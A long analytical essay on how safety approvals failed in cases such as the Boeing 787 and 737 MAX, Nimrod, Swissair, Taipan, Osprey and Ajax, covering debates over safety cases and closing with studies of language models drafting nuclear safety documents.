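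The 787's wings contain carbon fibre, which conducts electricity poorly, so Boeing added copper foil to spread the current from a lightning strike and protect the fuel. In late 2018 Boeing decided the foil was unnecessary, and it built about 40 sets of wings without the foil before getting approval. The FAA's Boeing office rejected the change on 22 February 2019. Boeing appealed, and FAA managers reversed the decision a week later.

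Michael Collins, a retired FAA engineer who had sat on the rudder board, told the committee that during the earlier certification of the 787, an FAA engineer proposed enclosing the lithium-ion batteries in a steel container. Managers did not support the idea and left the decision to Boeing's unit, which found that the batteries complied without the container. Boeing added a steel enclosure after batteries failed in 2013.

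Managers are entitled to overrule specialists, who can be too cautious, and neither MAX crash involved the rudder cable. But showing that everyone followed the procedure does not address an engineer's claim that the cable is exposed. These disputes also weaken the case for the simplest remedy for delegation, moving the work back to the FAA, because an FAA engineer's finding protects passengers only if the engineer's managers are willing to act on it.

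### The case for delegation

The Special Committee judged the certification system much more favourably than the House committee did. It found the system effective, robust and an important contributor to the world's safest aviation system. It recommended improving the certification system but warned against dismantling it.

Its main evidence was that deaths on American airlines had fallen from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in the 1996 financial year to 0.6 in 2019. Certification accounts for some of the fall, but the comparison overstates its contribution. The 1996 figure includes the ValuJet and TWA 800 crashes, which together killed 340 people. The 2019 figure excludes both MAX crashes because the airlines were Indonesian and Ethiopian, although the FAA had certified the aircraft. Better training, maintenance and air traffic control also reduced deaths.

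The committee described its approach as "collaborative, not investigatory", and did not try to find fault. This may have encouraged people to speak freely about the system in general, but it was a poor way to discover what particular people at Boeing had failed to tell the FAA.

The Inspector General reported in 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, although weaknesses in FAA guidance had led to a serious misunderstanding of MCAS. This finding counts against the charge that the two organisations ignored the rules, but it also implies that people could follow the process and still approve an aircraft with this fault, so stricter enforcement of the same process would not have been enough.

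Republicans on the House committee did not endorse its report. The Democratic staff investigated only Boeing's ODA unit, so their evidence is of little use in judging whether delegation works at other manufacturers.

The strongest practical argument for delegation is the number of engineers the FAA would need to replace it. If each of Boeing's 1,500 delegates spent a tenth of their time on findings, the FAA would need 150 full-time engineers to do the same work, about six times as many as its Boeing office had. It would have to hire people who understood Boeing's designs, most of whom work for Boeing, and their knowledge would go out of date after they left the company. Aviation authorities around the world delegate for this reason, and the FAA has done so for more than 50 years.

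That argument supports using delegates, but does not justify giving them the most critical work or weakening the checks on them. In February 2017, a month before the FAA approved the MAX, unions representing FAA staff objected to a plan to cut engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60%. They warned that audits after certification were unlikely to catch an unsafe design.

### What Congress changed in 2020

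Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Several of its provisions correspond closely to what went wrong with MCAS.

Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew. They must also disclose failures they expect to be hazardous or catastrophic, and correct earlier submissions if a design change makes them materially wrong. Under these rules, Boeing would have had to report the March 2016 redesign to the FAA's certification staff. It is less clear whether Boeing would have had to report the ten-second reaction, because it had kept the failure in the hazardous class only for steep turns.

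The Act also requires the FAA to review and validate the assumptions about human behaviour behind a safety assessment before it delegates the related findings, except for routine tasks. For the MAX, this would have covered the assumption that pilots would respond within about four seconds. The rule's effect depends on what the FAA accepts as validation. An official who only compared Boeing's figure with the FAA's own unsupported guidance on reaction times would have approved the figure.

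Delegates gained some protection. The FAA must approve each new appointment to a unit like Boeing's, and delegates can speak to FAA staff directly. The law bans supervisors at the company from harassing or threatening a delegate to influence a finding. But Boeing still pays its delegates, and Congress could not easily have changed that without ending the arrangement.

### The 2024 expert panel

The Act required an expert panel to examine the safety culture of companies with ODA units. The panel reported on Boeing in February 2024, after reading more than 4,000 pages of company documents and interviewing over 250 people. It found a "disconnect" between what Boeing's senior managers said about safety and what other employees experienced. Staff also questioned whether the company's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation.

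Boeing had reorganised the management of its ODA unit by then, and the panel thought this had reduced the opportunities for interference. But managers could still retaliate through a delegate's salary or ranking for layoffs. This is harder to police than a threat, because a delegate who gets a small pay rise may never know whether an unwelcome finding was the reason.

In January 2024, shortly before the panel reported, a plug covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Boeing's workers had left out the bolts meant to hold it in place, so this was a production fault in a sound design. The FAA capped MAX production until October 2025 (Quartz, 2026).

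The FAA later sought $3.1 million in fines for alleged safety violations between September 2023 and February 2024, according to Fortune (2025). One allegation was that a Boeing employee outside the ODA unit had pressed a delegate to sign off a MAX that the delegate had decided did not comply, so that Boeing could deliver it on time. If the allegation is true, a delegate was under direct pressure about three years after Congress had made interference illegal, but at least one delegate also seems to have been willing to say no.

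### Approving a design and certifying an aircraft

The door failure and the MCAS crashes involved separate approvals. News reports often obscure this difference by saying that Boeing can "certify its own planes".

| Approval | What it covers | Who issues it for the MAX |
|---|---|---|
| Type certificate | The design of a model | The FAA, relying partly on findings by Boeing's delegates |
| Production Limitation Record | Permission to build that model | The FAA |
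| Airworthiness certificate | One finished aircraft | Boeing's delegates before the 2019 grounding; the FAA alone until September 2025; Boeing and the FAA in alternate weeks for some aircraft until July 2026; Boeing's delegates since then |

The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX after the crashes. When it cleared the aircraft to fly again in 2020, it said in its updates on the MAX that its staff would inspect each new one in person. In 2022 it also took away Boeing's authority to issue these certificates for the 787, because of poor production quality.

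This did not address the main cause of the MAX crashes. MCAS worked as Boeing had designed it, so even a perfect inspection of a finished aircraft would not have exposed the danger. But a thorough inspection could have caught the broken sensor alert, because the approved design required a working one.

In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing issue certificates again for some aircraft, with the company and the agency taking alternate weeks. According to the FAA (2026), their findings on production quality were comparable over eight months, and Boeing regained full authority for both models on 20 July 2026. The FAA says its inspectors can now spend more time looking for problems earlier in production. That is a good reason for the change, because defects such as missing bolts are easier to see before panels cover them.

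Having Boeing's delegates and FAA inspectors certify aircraft in alternating weeks allowed a fairer comparison than watching Boeing's results improve, but it still leaves some doubt about rare faults. If Boeing certified 180 aircraft in those months and none had a particular defect, the true rate of that defect could still be as high as one in 60. Boeing's delegates also knew that FAA inspectors would be doing the same job the following week, which is no longer true.

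Boeing is meanwhile increasing production. It has opened a fourth MAX assembly line, in Everett, Washington, and aims to build 52 MAXs a month in 2027. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reported in late November that the new line still had to complete an FAA audit before deliveries could begin.

### The MAX 7 and MAX 10

The FAA approved the MAX 7, the smallest version, on 3 August 2026. In its announcement, the FAA said it had carried out or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and crew alerts. It had delegated much of this work on the original MAX.

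The review took almost a decade, compared with five years for the original. Some of that time went into making the aircraft safer. The FAA required Boeing to redesign the engine's anti-ice system, which could overheat the air inlet and weaken the structure around it. Boeing had asked in 2023 for a temporary exemption to deliver the MAX 7 before fixing this, but withdrew the request after the door failure. ABC News' *FAA certifies Boeing's new 737 Max 7 jetliner for flight* (2026) reported that Stephanie Pope, the head of Boeing's airliner business, attributed part of the delay to the pandemic and the move to new certification processes.

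The FAA then certified the MAX 10, the largest version, on 20 October. It was the first airliner certified under the full requirements of the 2020 Act, as Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*. The programme included nearly 1,000 test flights.

In July, when the 737-10's flight tests were complete, only 32% of its system safety assessments were, according to Boeing's *737-10 completes final certification flight* (2026). The FAA approved the aircraft about three months later. Engineers may work on an assessment for years before Boeing counts it as complete, so this does not show that anyone rushed. But an assessment finished after the last test flight can't change what the pilots test unless someone reopens the test programme. The assessments completed in those three months would be a good place for a reviewer to start looking for weak documents.

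The approval also set deadlines for the rest of the fleet. The 2020 Act had given Boeing until December 2022 to get the MAX 7 and MAX 10 approved without a modern crew-alerting system. Congress waived the deadline that month but in return required safety improvements across the MAX fleet, according to Air Freight News' *US FAA to review Boeing cockpit alerting system for MAX 10*.

The improvements include a "synthetic" angle-of-attack system, which adds a further check on the aircraft's two physical sensors, and a way for pilots to silence overspeed warnings and false stall warnings like those on the accident flights. From October 2027 the FAA may not issue an airworthiness certificate for any new MAX without these features. Airlines have until October 2029 to fit them to the aircraft they already fly.

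## What the cases share and where they differ

The seven cases span civil certification and the armed forces of three countries.

| Case | Who wrote the main documents | Who paid | Who reviewed them | What was wrong | Who knew | Pressure | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nimrod | BAE Systems, then the MOD project team | MOD | QinetiQ, which did not read BAE's reports | A "tolerable" grade for a fire risk that nobody had properly assessed | BAE knew what it had left open; crews knew the duct stayed hot | Budget cuts, two wars and a late replacement | The loss of XV230 in 2006 |
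| Swissair entertainment system | Hollingsead and Santa Barbara Aerospace | Interactive Flight Technologies | Santa Barbara, on the FAA's behalf; the FAA saw a project letter | The cabin bus switch did not cut the system's power | Hollingsead knew about the new connection but missed its importance | The supplier lost money when the system was off | The investigation after the 1998 crash, which the connection probably did not cause |
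| 787 battery | Boeing, with GS Yuasa's test data | Boeing | Boeing's delegates and FAA engineers | An unstated assumption that overheating would stay in one cell | Apparently nobody knew it was false, despite earlier battery failures | Not part of the NTSB's explanation | Two battery failures in January 2013 |
| 737 MAX | Boeing | Boeing | Boeing's delegates and FAA staff, some with outdated documents | A severity class that relied on a fast, correct response from pilots | Some Boeing engineers, pilots and delegates knew about the slow test pilot | Competition with Airbus and a promise of no simulator training | Crashes in 2018 and 2019 |
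| Taipan helmet display | Army test pilots, then operational evaluators | Australian military | Army aviation officials | Approval without a documented risk analysis | The test pilots and the officials who overruled them | Delivery came before safety, an inquiry found | Inquiries after the 2023 crash; the display's role is disputed |
| Osprey | V-22 programme office | US armed services | Officials with authority to accept the risk | Gearbox and clutch weaknesses that stayed unresolved for years | The programme office, which did not fully inform the services | No equivalent aircraft and slow repairs | Crashes in 2022 and 2023 |
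| Ajax | MOD and Army officials | MOD | Ministers and senior officers | Advice to ministers that understated the vibration risk | People inside the MOD | A late programme and retired predecessors | Soldiers' symptoms in 2025 |

In every row, organisations that wanted the equipment in use paid for the assessment. That explains little by itself, because manufacturers also pay for the assessments of airliners that never crash. The "who knew" column is more useful. In every case except the 787, somebody involved knew a fact that undermined the approval, although some, like Hollingsead's engineers, did not see why it mattered.

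### Four kinds of failure

The Nimrod analysis was never finished. BAE left the fatal hazard open, and the project team closed it without doing the missing work. The gap was visible in BAE's reports but not in the final hazard log. The writers also recorded a fire suppression system that the bay did not have, an error that more analysis at a desk would not have corrected.

On the 737 MAX, a design change left the analysis out of date. Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful while the certification plans still described the earlier version. Even this case fits that description imperfectly, because Boeing did reassess the new version and wrongly kept the "major" rating. The assumption that pilots would respond in four seconds was also older than the change. It came from the FAA's own guidance, so FAA staff might still have accepted it if they had seen up-to-date documents.

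The Swissair system is the closest case to the MAX. Hollingsead changed from a plan that was compatible with the smoke procedure to one that was not. But Hollingsead seems never to have analysed the procedure, so the change did not make an existing analysis outdated.

The 787's battery assessment was complete, matched the design and met the numerical targets. It failed because it relied on a false assumption that satisfied the rule. To find the problem, a reviewer had to ask what would need to be true for the damage to stay within one cell.

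In the Taipan and Osprey cases, specialists recorded a danger and officials accepted it. The Taipan case also resembles the Nimrod case, because the risk analysis that should have supported the decision was missing. Ajax began like the Taipan, with a 2018 safety notice and restrictions on driving. But by November 2025, the minister who declared the vehicle ready had papers that understated the vibration risk, although people in the MOD knew about it. He could not knowingly accept a risk that his officials had not properly described, so Ajax fits none of the four kinds well.

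A remedy for one kind of failure may not prevent the others. A rule against open hazards would have stopped or at least delayed the Nimrod safety case, but the 787 assessment would still have passed. Better control of document versions might have helped the FAA with MCAS, but it would not have helped with the Taipan, where the officials had the right report and disagreed with it.

### Leveson's argument about bias

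*The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defines a safety case narrowly, as an argument for why a system is safe. Leveson thought that making such an argument invited confirmation bias, because people would neglect evidence against their conclusion. Richard Hawkins explains in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* that writing the case late makes this worse, because developers are under more pressure to show that a design is safe once it is finished.

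Leveson preferred rules that tell engineers which safety work to do. In 2014 she debated this with Les Chambers on a mailing list for safety engineers. Chambers, who had written a safety case for an underground railway, argued that developers select their evidence under any regime, and that a company can run a required test and produce beautiful paperwork without learning much about its product. Leveson replied in the *NYTimes* thread (2014) that following a required process "is not subject to confirmation bias", because the developer does not choose what to show the regulator.

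Boeing's record supports Chambers. The company certified the 787 and the MAX under the civil process, which requires particular analyses but not a safety case in the British sense. Its engineers still kept a lower severity class after one test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, and left the false sensor reading out of the simulator test.

Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld University, thought Leveson was stretching a term from psychology. In the *NYTimes* thread, he asked why, if confirmation bias was such a big problem, the engineers who make findings for the FAA did not suffer from it "in spades". He seems to have assumed that they did not. The FAA grounded the MAX five years later, and what investigators learned about Boeing's delegates made his assumption harder to defend. But this evidence does not support Leveson's contrast between the two systems either, because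 it suggests that both have the same weakness.

In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a second thread on the list, one engineer knew of companies that presented the same evidence for the same equipment in civil certification and in safety cases, and he saw no systematic bias. Another had set out to argue that an emergency door release, which an official accident inquiry had recommended, made a passenger train safer. The evidence indicated that the release increased the overall risk, and that removing or disabling it would be safer. One anecdote can't establish how often writers change their minds, but it shows that someone who sets out to argue that a system is safer can still conclude the opposite.

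Hobbs (2015) was more pessimistic in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, writing that researchers had shown it to be extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. If so, someone other than the writer has to look for its flaws.

### What her critics proposed

Peter Wilkinson made this argument at length in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He had regulated North Sea oil and gas after the Piper Alpha disaster and later helped to design Australia's offshore regulator, so he was defending a system he had helped to build. He objected to Leveson's statement that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. She gave no source for it, and he said the North Sea figures did not support it.

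Wilkinson also thought Leveson relied too heavily on the Nimrod accident. Leveson used the same example in her 2011 testimony to the US Senate, *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, which the MIT Energy Initiative published. She said the accident report cited the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the loss. Her account is incomplete, because the report also concluded that a competent safety case would have saved the aircraft.

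To counter confirmation bias, he wanted a regulator with the skill and status to challenge the company's argument. Leveson doubted that the United States would pay for enough such regulators. She also reported that some American companies, mainly in industries with poor safety cultures, were promoting safety cases to escape the rigorous hazard analysis that existing rules required. Wilkinson denied that industry had wanted safety cases because they were cheap, and credited them to Lord Cullen's inquiry into Piper Alpha. Both could be right, since a demanding system set up after a disaster may later appeal to companies that hope to run a weaker version of it.

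Leveson's best counter-example was the US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, which has an excellent record and does not use safety cases. Wilkinson replied that one organisation runs those submarines and that they are much alike, whereas offshore platforms differ in design, equipment and ownership. The distinction is reasonable, but it suggests that detailed rules might have suited the Nimrod better than they would suit Wilkinson's own industry, since one air force flew a small fleet of similar aircraft.

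Hawkins proposes that people writing the argument stop after each level of claims to search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. He distinguishes a rebuttal, which is evidence that the claim is false, from an undercutting challenge, which shows that the support offered does not establish the claim. The Nimrod's maintenance records rebutted the claim that fuel couplings hardly ever leaked. The 787's battery figures were open to an undercutting challenge, because the good record of GS Yuasa's industrial cells was real but did not show how the cells would behave in an aircraft.

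### Kelly's seven traps

Tim Kelly, one of the main developers of modern safety case methods, was also a frank critic of how people used them. Haddon-Cave recommended Kelly's 2008 article "Are Safety Cases Working?" to nuclear engineers for its list of seven traps. Most of these traps have a recognisable counterpart in the cases discussed here.

| Trap | What people do | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
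| Apologetic safety case | Explain why a known flaw is acceptable, to avoid redesigning the system | Extra training for the Taipan display |
| Document-centric view | Aim to produce a document instead of a convincing argument | The Nimrod handover |
| Approximation to the truth | Leave out the rough edges | Advice to ministers about Ajax |
| Prescriptive safety case | Supply routine detail that never adds up to an argument | Santa Barbara's letter about a "telephone installation" |
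| Shelf-ware | File the finished case and never use it | The Nimrod case, fully accessible from one terminal |
| Imbalance of skills | Employ people who can write the case but not people who can challenge it | Certifiers who did not know the MD-11 well enough |
| Illusion of pictures | Trust an argument because its diagrams are impressive | None of the seven, as far as the inquiries found |

The list is less helpful for the 787. Kelly was mainly describing how people write and use safety cases, and Boeing could have avoided nearly all of the traps while still believing that a failure would stay in one cell. His sixth trap comes closest to applying, because a good challenger might have asked what that belief was based on.

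### Faulty reasoning in real safety arguments

Kelly drew on experience, whereas Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, counted faults in three real safety arguments. They found eight publicly available arguments and chose the three that people without specialist knowledge could most easily analyse. Two of the researchers read each argument independently and then agreed on which of their objections were sound. They judged the reasoning, not whether the systems were safe.

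The first argument supported a plan to let aircraft in European airspace fly with less vertical distance between them. The reviewers agreed on 29 fallacies in its nine pages of diagrams. They agreed on 14 in two pages about managing all European airspace as one system, and on only two in 22 pages about storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay.

Many of the fallacies involved evidence that had little to do with the claim. For example, the first argument had four reasons to believe that the design of the pilots' training was valid, but three were merely that somebody had specified parts of the training. The whole-airspace argument was that the airspace would be safe if each region was safe, but it did not cover what happens when controllers in one region hand an aircraft over to the next.

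Of the 45 fallacies the two reviewers finally accepted, only eight had been on both of their lists. One reason is that one reviewer stopped marking a bad inference that kept recurring in the first argument, while the other marked it every time. But the first argument also had 13 fallacies of other types, and none of these was on both lists. A third reader would probably have found more, so one reviewer finding no fallacies is weak evidence that an argument is sound.

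The study covered only three arguments. Two were preliminary, and the researchers chose all three partly because they were easy to follow, so the counts do not show how common faults are in safety cases generally.

Greenwell and colleagues listed 33 fallacies that reviewers should look for, including samples that are too small, which fits GS Yuasa's single nail test, and ignoring available counter-evidence, which fits the Nimrod's leaks. A careful reader could have questioned the nail test from the description alone, but would have needed the maintenance records to know that the rate stated for the leaks was wrong. The researchers left wishful thinking off the list because it rarely appears explicitly in a safety argument. For example, the belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" influenced the people doing the work, but nobody had to write it down as a step in the argument, so a reviewer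 could miss it.

### Checks that could not bring bad news

Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, describe safety activities that give people unjustified assurance. The extreme case is a check that would give the same result whether or not the equipment was dangerous.

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a design has a fatal flaw. An inspector passes 95% of designs, flawed or not. A pass from this inspector adds a signature to the file but leaves the chance of a flaw at 10%. A better inspector also passes 95% of sound designs but only 20% of flawed ones. A pass from the better inspector reduces the chance of a flaw to about 2%.

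QinetiQ's approval of the Nimrod safety case was close to the first kind of check, because the company's staff had not read the reports. The FAA's extra tests of Swissair's entertainment system could have found a flammable material or a dangerous seat back, but not a badly chosen power supply. Boeing's simulator test of MCAS was somewhat better. It could have shown that pilots struggled with a moving stabiliser, but not that they struggled when a false sensor reading also set off several other warnings.

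This idea explains little about the Taipan. The test pilots' check found problems and the Army approved the upgrade anyway, so better tests would not have helped.

### Research on whether safety cases work

Safety cases have been used for decades, but researchers still have little evidence that they make anything safer. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2021) found very little research that tried to answer the question. All three researchers worked at the University of York, where much of the method originated, so they had no obvious reason to be harsh. The main earlier evaluation, which NASA published in 2017, relied on existing literature and interviews. Reports of successful projects were "little more than detailed anecdotes".

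Wilkinson cited a more favourable 2003 review, by the consultancy Vectra, of British experience with safety case regulations. Vectra found good support for the view that the regulations improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before. But the review was about perceived benefits, and people who have spent a lot of money on a safety case may be inclined to think it was worthwhile.

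Habli and colleagues point out that nobody has answered this question for most other safety activities either, so they want to compare safety cases with the alternatives. In one study they outline, some engineers would write a structured safety case for aircraft software, while others would use a detailed hazard log or the records required by the usual software standard. Researchers would assess how well the engineers understood the dangers, then count safety events involving the software over five years. They suggest that a clearer argument might make little difference for a familiar braking system but help with an aircraft that taxis itself.

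Even a large benefit would be hard to detect. Suppose two equal groups of aircraft had 20 software-related events under one method and 10 under the other. If the methods were equally good, chance would still produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. Fatal accidents are far rarer, so a study that counted only those would have almost no chance of detecting a difference. Companies are also unlikely to pay for the same safety work twice to compare methods. Habli and colleagues therefore want researchers to study the intermediate steps, such as whether a contradiction found by a safety engineer leads to a design change. They also suggest that part of the benefit may come from the effort of writing, which could help engineers understand their system better.

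Research on new methods has a similar gap. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a NASA study of ways to calculate how confident people should be in a safety argument, found that proponents seldom tested their methods with controlled experiments or past cases. They usually presented one example with a plausible answer. Hawkins helped write the 2021 appeal for better evidence, but in 2025 he illustrated his own method with a simplified insulin pump. By the standard he and his colleagues had set, such an example can explain a method but cannot show that it works in industry.

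Rae and McDermid (2012), in *Goal-Based Safety Standards*, asked whether evidence favoured detailed rules or general safety goals, and reached no definite conclusion.

### Cases chosen because they failed

All seven cases became well known because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often approval on paper fails. They also cannot show that a shared feature is dangerous, because that feature may be just as common in documents for safe equipment.

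Suppose 10 out of 1,000 safety documents hide a serious danger. All 10 contain passages copied from older documents, but so do 490 of the others. Someone who studied only those 10 would find copying in every one and might conclude that it was the cause. A regulator who checked all 500 documents with copied passages would find a serious danger in only 2% of them, compared with 1% of the whole set.

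The FAA delegated most of the MAX's certification plans, but delegation on that scale was normal for American manufacturers. The last column of the opening table has a similar bias, because accidents exposed most of these dangers, and there is usually no public inquiry when a reviewer finds a flaw in time. For example, the FAA made Boeing redesign the MAX 7's engine anti-ice system before approving the aircraft.

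Some evidence comes from documents that were not chosen because of an accident. The FAA's 1996 audit found a fault in all 19 of the Santa Barbara certificates it examined, but no particular threat to safety. Haddon-Cave found the same shortcomings in many military safety cases besides the Nimrod's. The Military Aviation Authority later found collections of evidence with no coherent argument, and Greenwell and colleagues found fallacies in all three of their examples. Faulty safety documents therefore seem to be common even though disasters are rare. In the *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* thread, Ladkin warned that an argument full of holes does not prove that the system is unsafe. The equipment may be sound anyway, or other precautions may prevent an accident.

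### Hindsight

After a crash, investigators know which of thousands of pages to reread. A test pilot's ten-second reaction time looks like an obvious warning now, but Boeing's engineers saw it among many other results.

People recognised some of the warnings at the time. The Taipan's test pilots rated the display unacceptable and refused to change their rating. BAE's analysts left the Nimrod fire hazard open. A Boeing engineer asked whether the slow reaction meant that MCAS should be rated catastrophic. Other warnings were less clear. When 787 batteries failed during development, the suppliers redesigned parts of the electronics, which must have seemed sensible.

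Specialists sometimes give clear warnings about hazards that never cause an accident. At least 18 FAA officials opposed approving the MAX because of its exposed rudder cable, but the cable played no part in either crash. Nobody has counted how often this happens, so the cases cannot show how often managers are wrong to overrule their specialists. They do support asking managers to give a written reason when they overrule one.

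Hindsight is less of a problem for Haddon-Cave's main conclusion about the Nimrod. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the safety case had 100 hazards, each with five factual statements, and that each statement took an hour to check. One engineer could have checked them all in about three months without knowing which hazard would prove fatal, and the actual safety case took nearly four years to produce.

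### The success of airline flying

Airliners approved through similar paperwork are very safe. Strigini (2025), a specialist in dependable computing, cited scheduled air transport as an area with "remarkably safe operation" under rules that require a demonstration of safety before a system enters use. Given this record, the 787 and MAX cases do not by themselves show that civil certification does not work.

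Safety paperwork is only part of the reason airliners are safe. Most parts of a new airliner resemble parts that have flown for years, so service experience has already exposed many of the mistakes in older assessments. That experience helps less with new features. British military guidance has used a diagram, the McDermid Square, to call for more evidence and more independent review as the problem and the solution become less familiar. The 787's lithium-ion batteries and the MAX's flight-control software were both unfamiliar enough to warrant this extra scrutiny. Novelty justifies closer review, but it does not mean a feature will fail, since airliners have introduced many other new features without a disaster.

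### Conclusions that survive

A few conclusions need only one good example. The Nimrod shows that three organisations can endorse a safety case that none of them has compared with the aircraft. The 787 shows that a complete assessment can meet every numerical target and still be wrong about the danger. The MAX shows that engineers can settle on a convenient assumption despite a required process.

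The cases contain a few comparisons that help test claims about causes. Boeing's delegates and the FAA's own engineers both missed the false assumption about the 787's battery, so delegation cannot be the whole explanation. Boeing had already designed a safer version of MCAS for a military tanker, so the company knew how to build one. Many of Ajax's failings outlasted the people in charge, which makes it hard to blame a few individuals.

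The cases do not establish that outsourcing, delegation or commercial pressure makes dangerous approvals more common, or that safety cases are better or worse than civil certification. To find out, researchers could take a random sample of approved documents and check their factual statements against the equipment, without knowing which equipment later had accidents.

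## Tests of language models that draft and review safety cases

The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years to write. In March 2026 an AI tool generated a 208-page document for a nuclear licence application in one day, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Department of Energy Unleashes AI to Reduce Reactor Licensing Timelines* (2026). The department said the task usually takes four to six weeks. The document described a generic reactor, so no regulator had to decide whether to accept it.

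Since 2023, researchers have tested safety cases drafted by language models. Most tests measure how complete a draft looks or how closely it resembles one written by a person, and few assess whether its argument is sound.

### How a model drafts a safety case

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce new text on request. Engineers give it a description of the equipment, the rules that apply, and project documents such as design descriptions and test reports. The documents together are often too long for the model to read at once, so other software splits them into passages and retrieves those that seem relevant to each part of the task.

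The engineers also supply a template, which may be a regulator's chapter outline or a GSN pattern with blanks for the system, its hazards and the evidence that each hazard is under control. The model fills in the template and cites its sources, and then a person checks the draft.

Moghaddam (2026), in *Compliance-by-Construction Argument Graphs*, proposes fixed rules for checking drafts automatically before a person reviews them. The rules would reject a draft if any claim had neither a link to approved evidence nor a label marking it as an assumption for a person to approve. Auditors could also see which model, instructions and sources produced each statement.

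These rules would exclude claims with no source, but a program that checks only for a link will accept a link to the wrong document. The Nimrod entry on fire suppression could have passed if its writer had cited a real document about a different compartment. Moghaddam acknowledges that a link to evidence does not guarantee that a claim is correct, and gives worked examples of the design but does not test how well it performs.

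### Plans, demonstrations and real submissions

The FAA wrote in its roadmap for AI safety that certification documents "can also be auto generated". DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has a programme called ARCOS on automated software certification. Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, cite both as examples of the "buzz" that led them to look for evidence. Neither example shows that an authority has accepted a safety case drafted by a model.

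The nuclear industry has more concrete projects, several of which the safety specialists Guerra and Khlaaf listed in a November 2025 report for the AI Now Institute. Westinghouse has built a model for licensing support, Lloyd's Register is working with Microsoft on nuclear power for ships, and Atomic Canyon has partnered with two US national laboratories. These announcements of tools and partnerships do not show that anyone has submitted the resulting documents.

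In the Department of Energy's demonstration, an AI tool took safety analyses that experts had already written and converted them into a chapter of an application to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial reactors. The demonstration therefore shows how quickly AI can reformat a safety analysis, but it is much weaker evidence that AI can do the analysis.

The department announced that the output showed quality, rigour and depth. Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) gives a more modest account, in which the expert who reviewed the draft compared it to a "Revision 0 document", or first version. A department spokesperson also said the tool needed to get better at telling a parameter's safety limits from its normal operating range. This is a serious weakness in a safety document, because a draft that confuses the two could present 950 degrees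 as routine for a reactor that normally runs at 700 and becomes unsafe at 1,000 (invented figures).

The tool also flagged missing and inconsistent information in its source documents, which may be more valuable than its speed. The department plans a pilot using approved safety documents from willing participants.

Regulators use AI as well. Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer, said in June 2026 that AI was shortening nuclear licensing reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*).

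AI developers also publish safety arguments about their own models. In 2025, for example, Anthropic released a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. None of the experiments described below tested a model on such a document.

### The early GPT-4 studies

The first experiments used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. According to a summary in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026), Sivakumar and colleagues had moderate success getting the model to produce GSN safety cases, but its knowledge of the subject was incomplete. Odu and colleagues later compared models' output with safety cases written by people. They called the results "relatively good" but not good enough to certify critical systems without human intervention.

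*Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2026) reuses the examples from both studies. It pairs the elements of each human argument with elements of the version by GPT-4o, a later model in the same family. By this measure, GPT-4o recovered 99% of the human elements in one set of examples and 75% in the other. It was much worse at connecting them, scoring 0.18 and 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and wrong links.

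They concluded that the model captured content more reliably than structure, but their evidence about content is weaker than it looks. Their measure pairs each human element with the closest model element still available, however poor the match, so a model can score well just by writing enough elements. In the set where GPT-4o recovered 75% of the human elements by this measure, its arguments had on average 71% as many elements as the human ones. The average similarity of the text was only 0.04 in one set and 0.11 in the other, where 1 is a perfect match.

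The scores for links are uncertain too. The original data included only the text of GPT-4o's elements, so Ikhwantri and Marijan had to ask the model for the links separately.

### A nuclear safety chapter

Idaho National Laboratory ran a more realistic test, described in *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026). The laboratory used a Microsoft drafting tool with GPT-4o to write the opening chapter of a preliminary safety analysis. The analysis covered a real building for testing small reactors, with a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor inside. The tool could draw on design descriptions, engineering calculations and failure analyses.

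The team also asked two newer models to write one section, on the site's major structures, and scored all three versions from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent).

| Quality | Microsoft tool with GPT-4o | ChatGPT with GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Technical meaning | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Traceability to sources | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The design document allows the containment building to leak up to 5,500 cubic centimetres per second at the test pressure. The GPT-4o draft put the limit at 10,500, a figure that appeared in none of the sources. A building that leaked 8,000 would fail the real test but pass the draft's. Both newer models gave the correct limit, although ChatGPT's section left out the reactor's emergency shutdown system.

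The evaluators gave Claude's section a perfect score for technical meaning, even though the section appears inconsistent. It described that shutdown system as using "2-out-of-4" voting, in which any two of four channels can trigger a shutdown, but then described only three channels, A, B and C. The design documents may contain both statements, or there may be a fourth channel somewhere else, but a safety engineer would still want an explanation.

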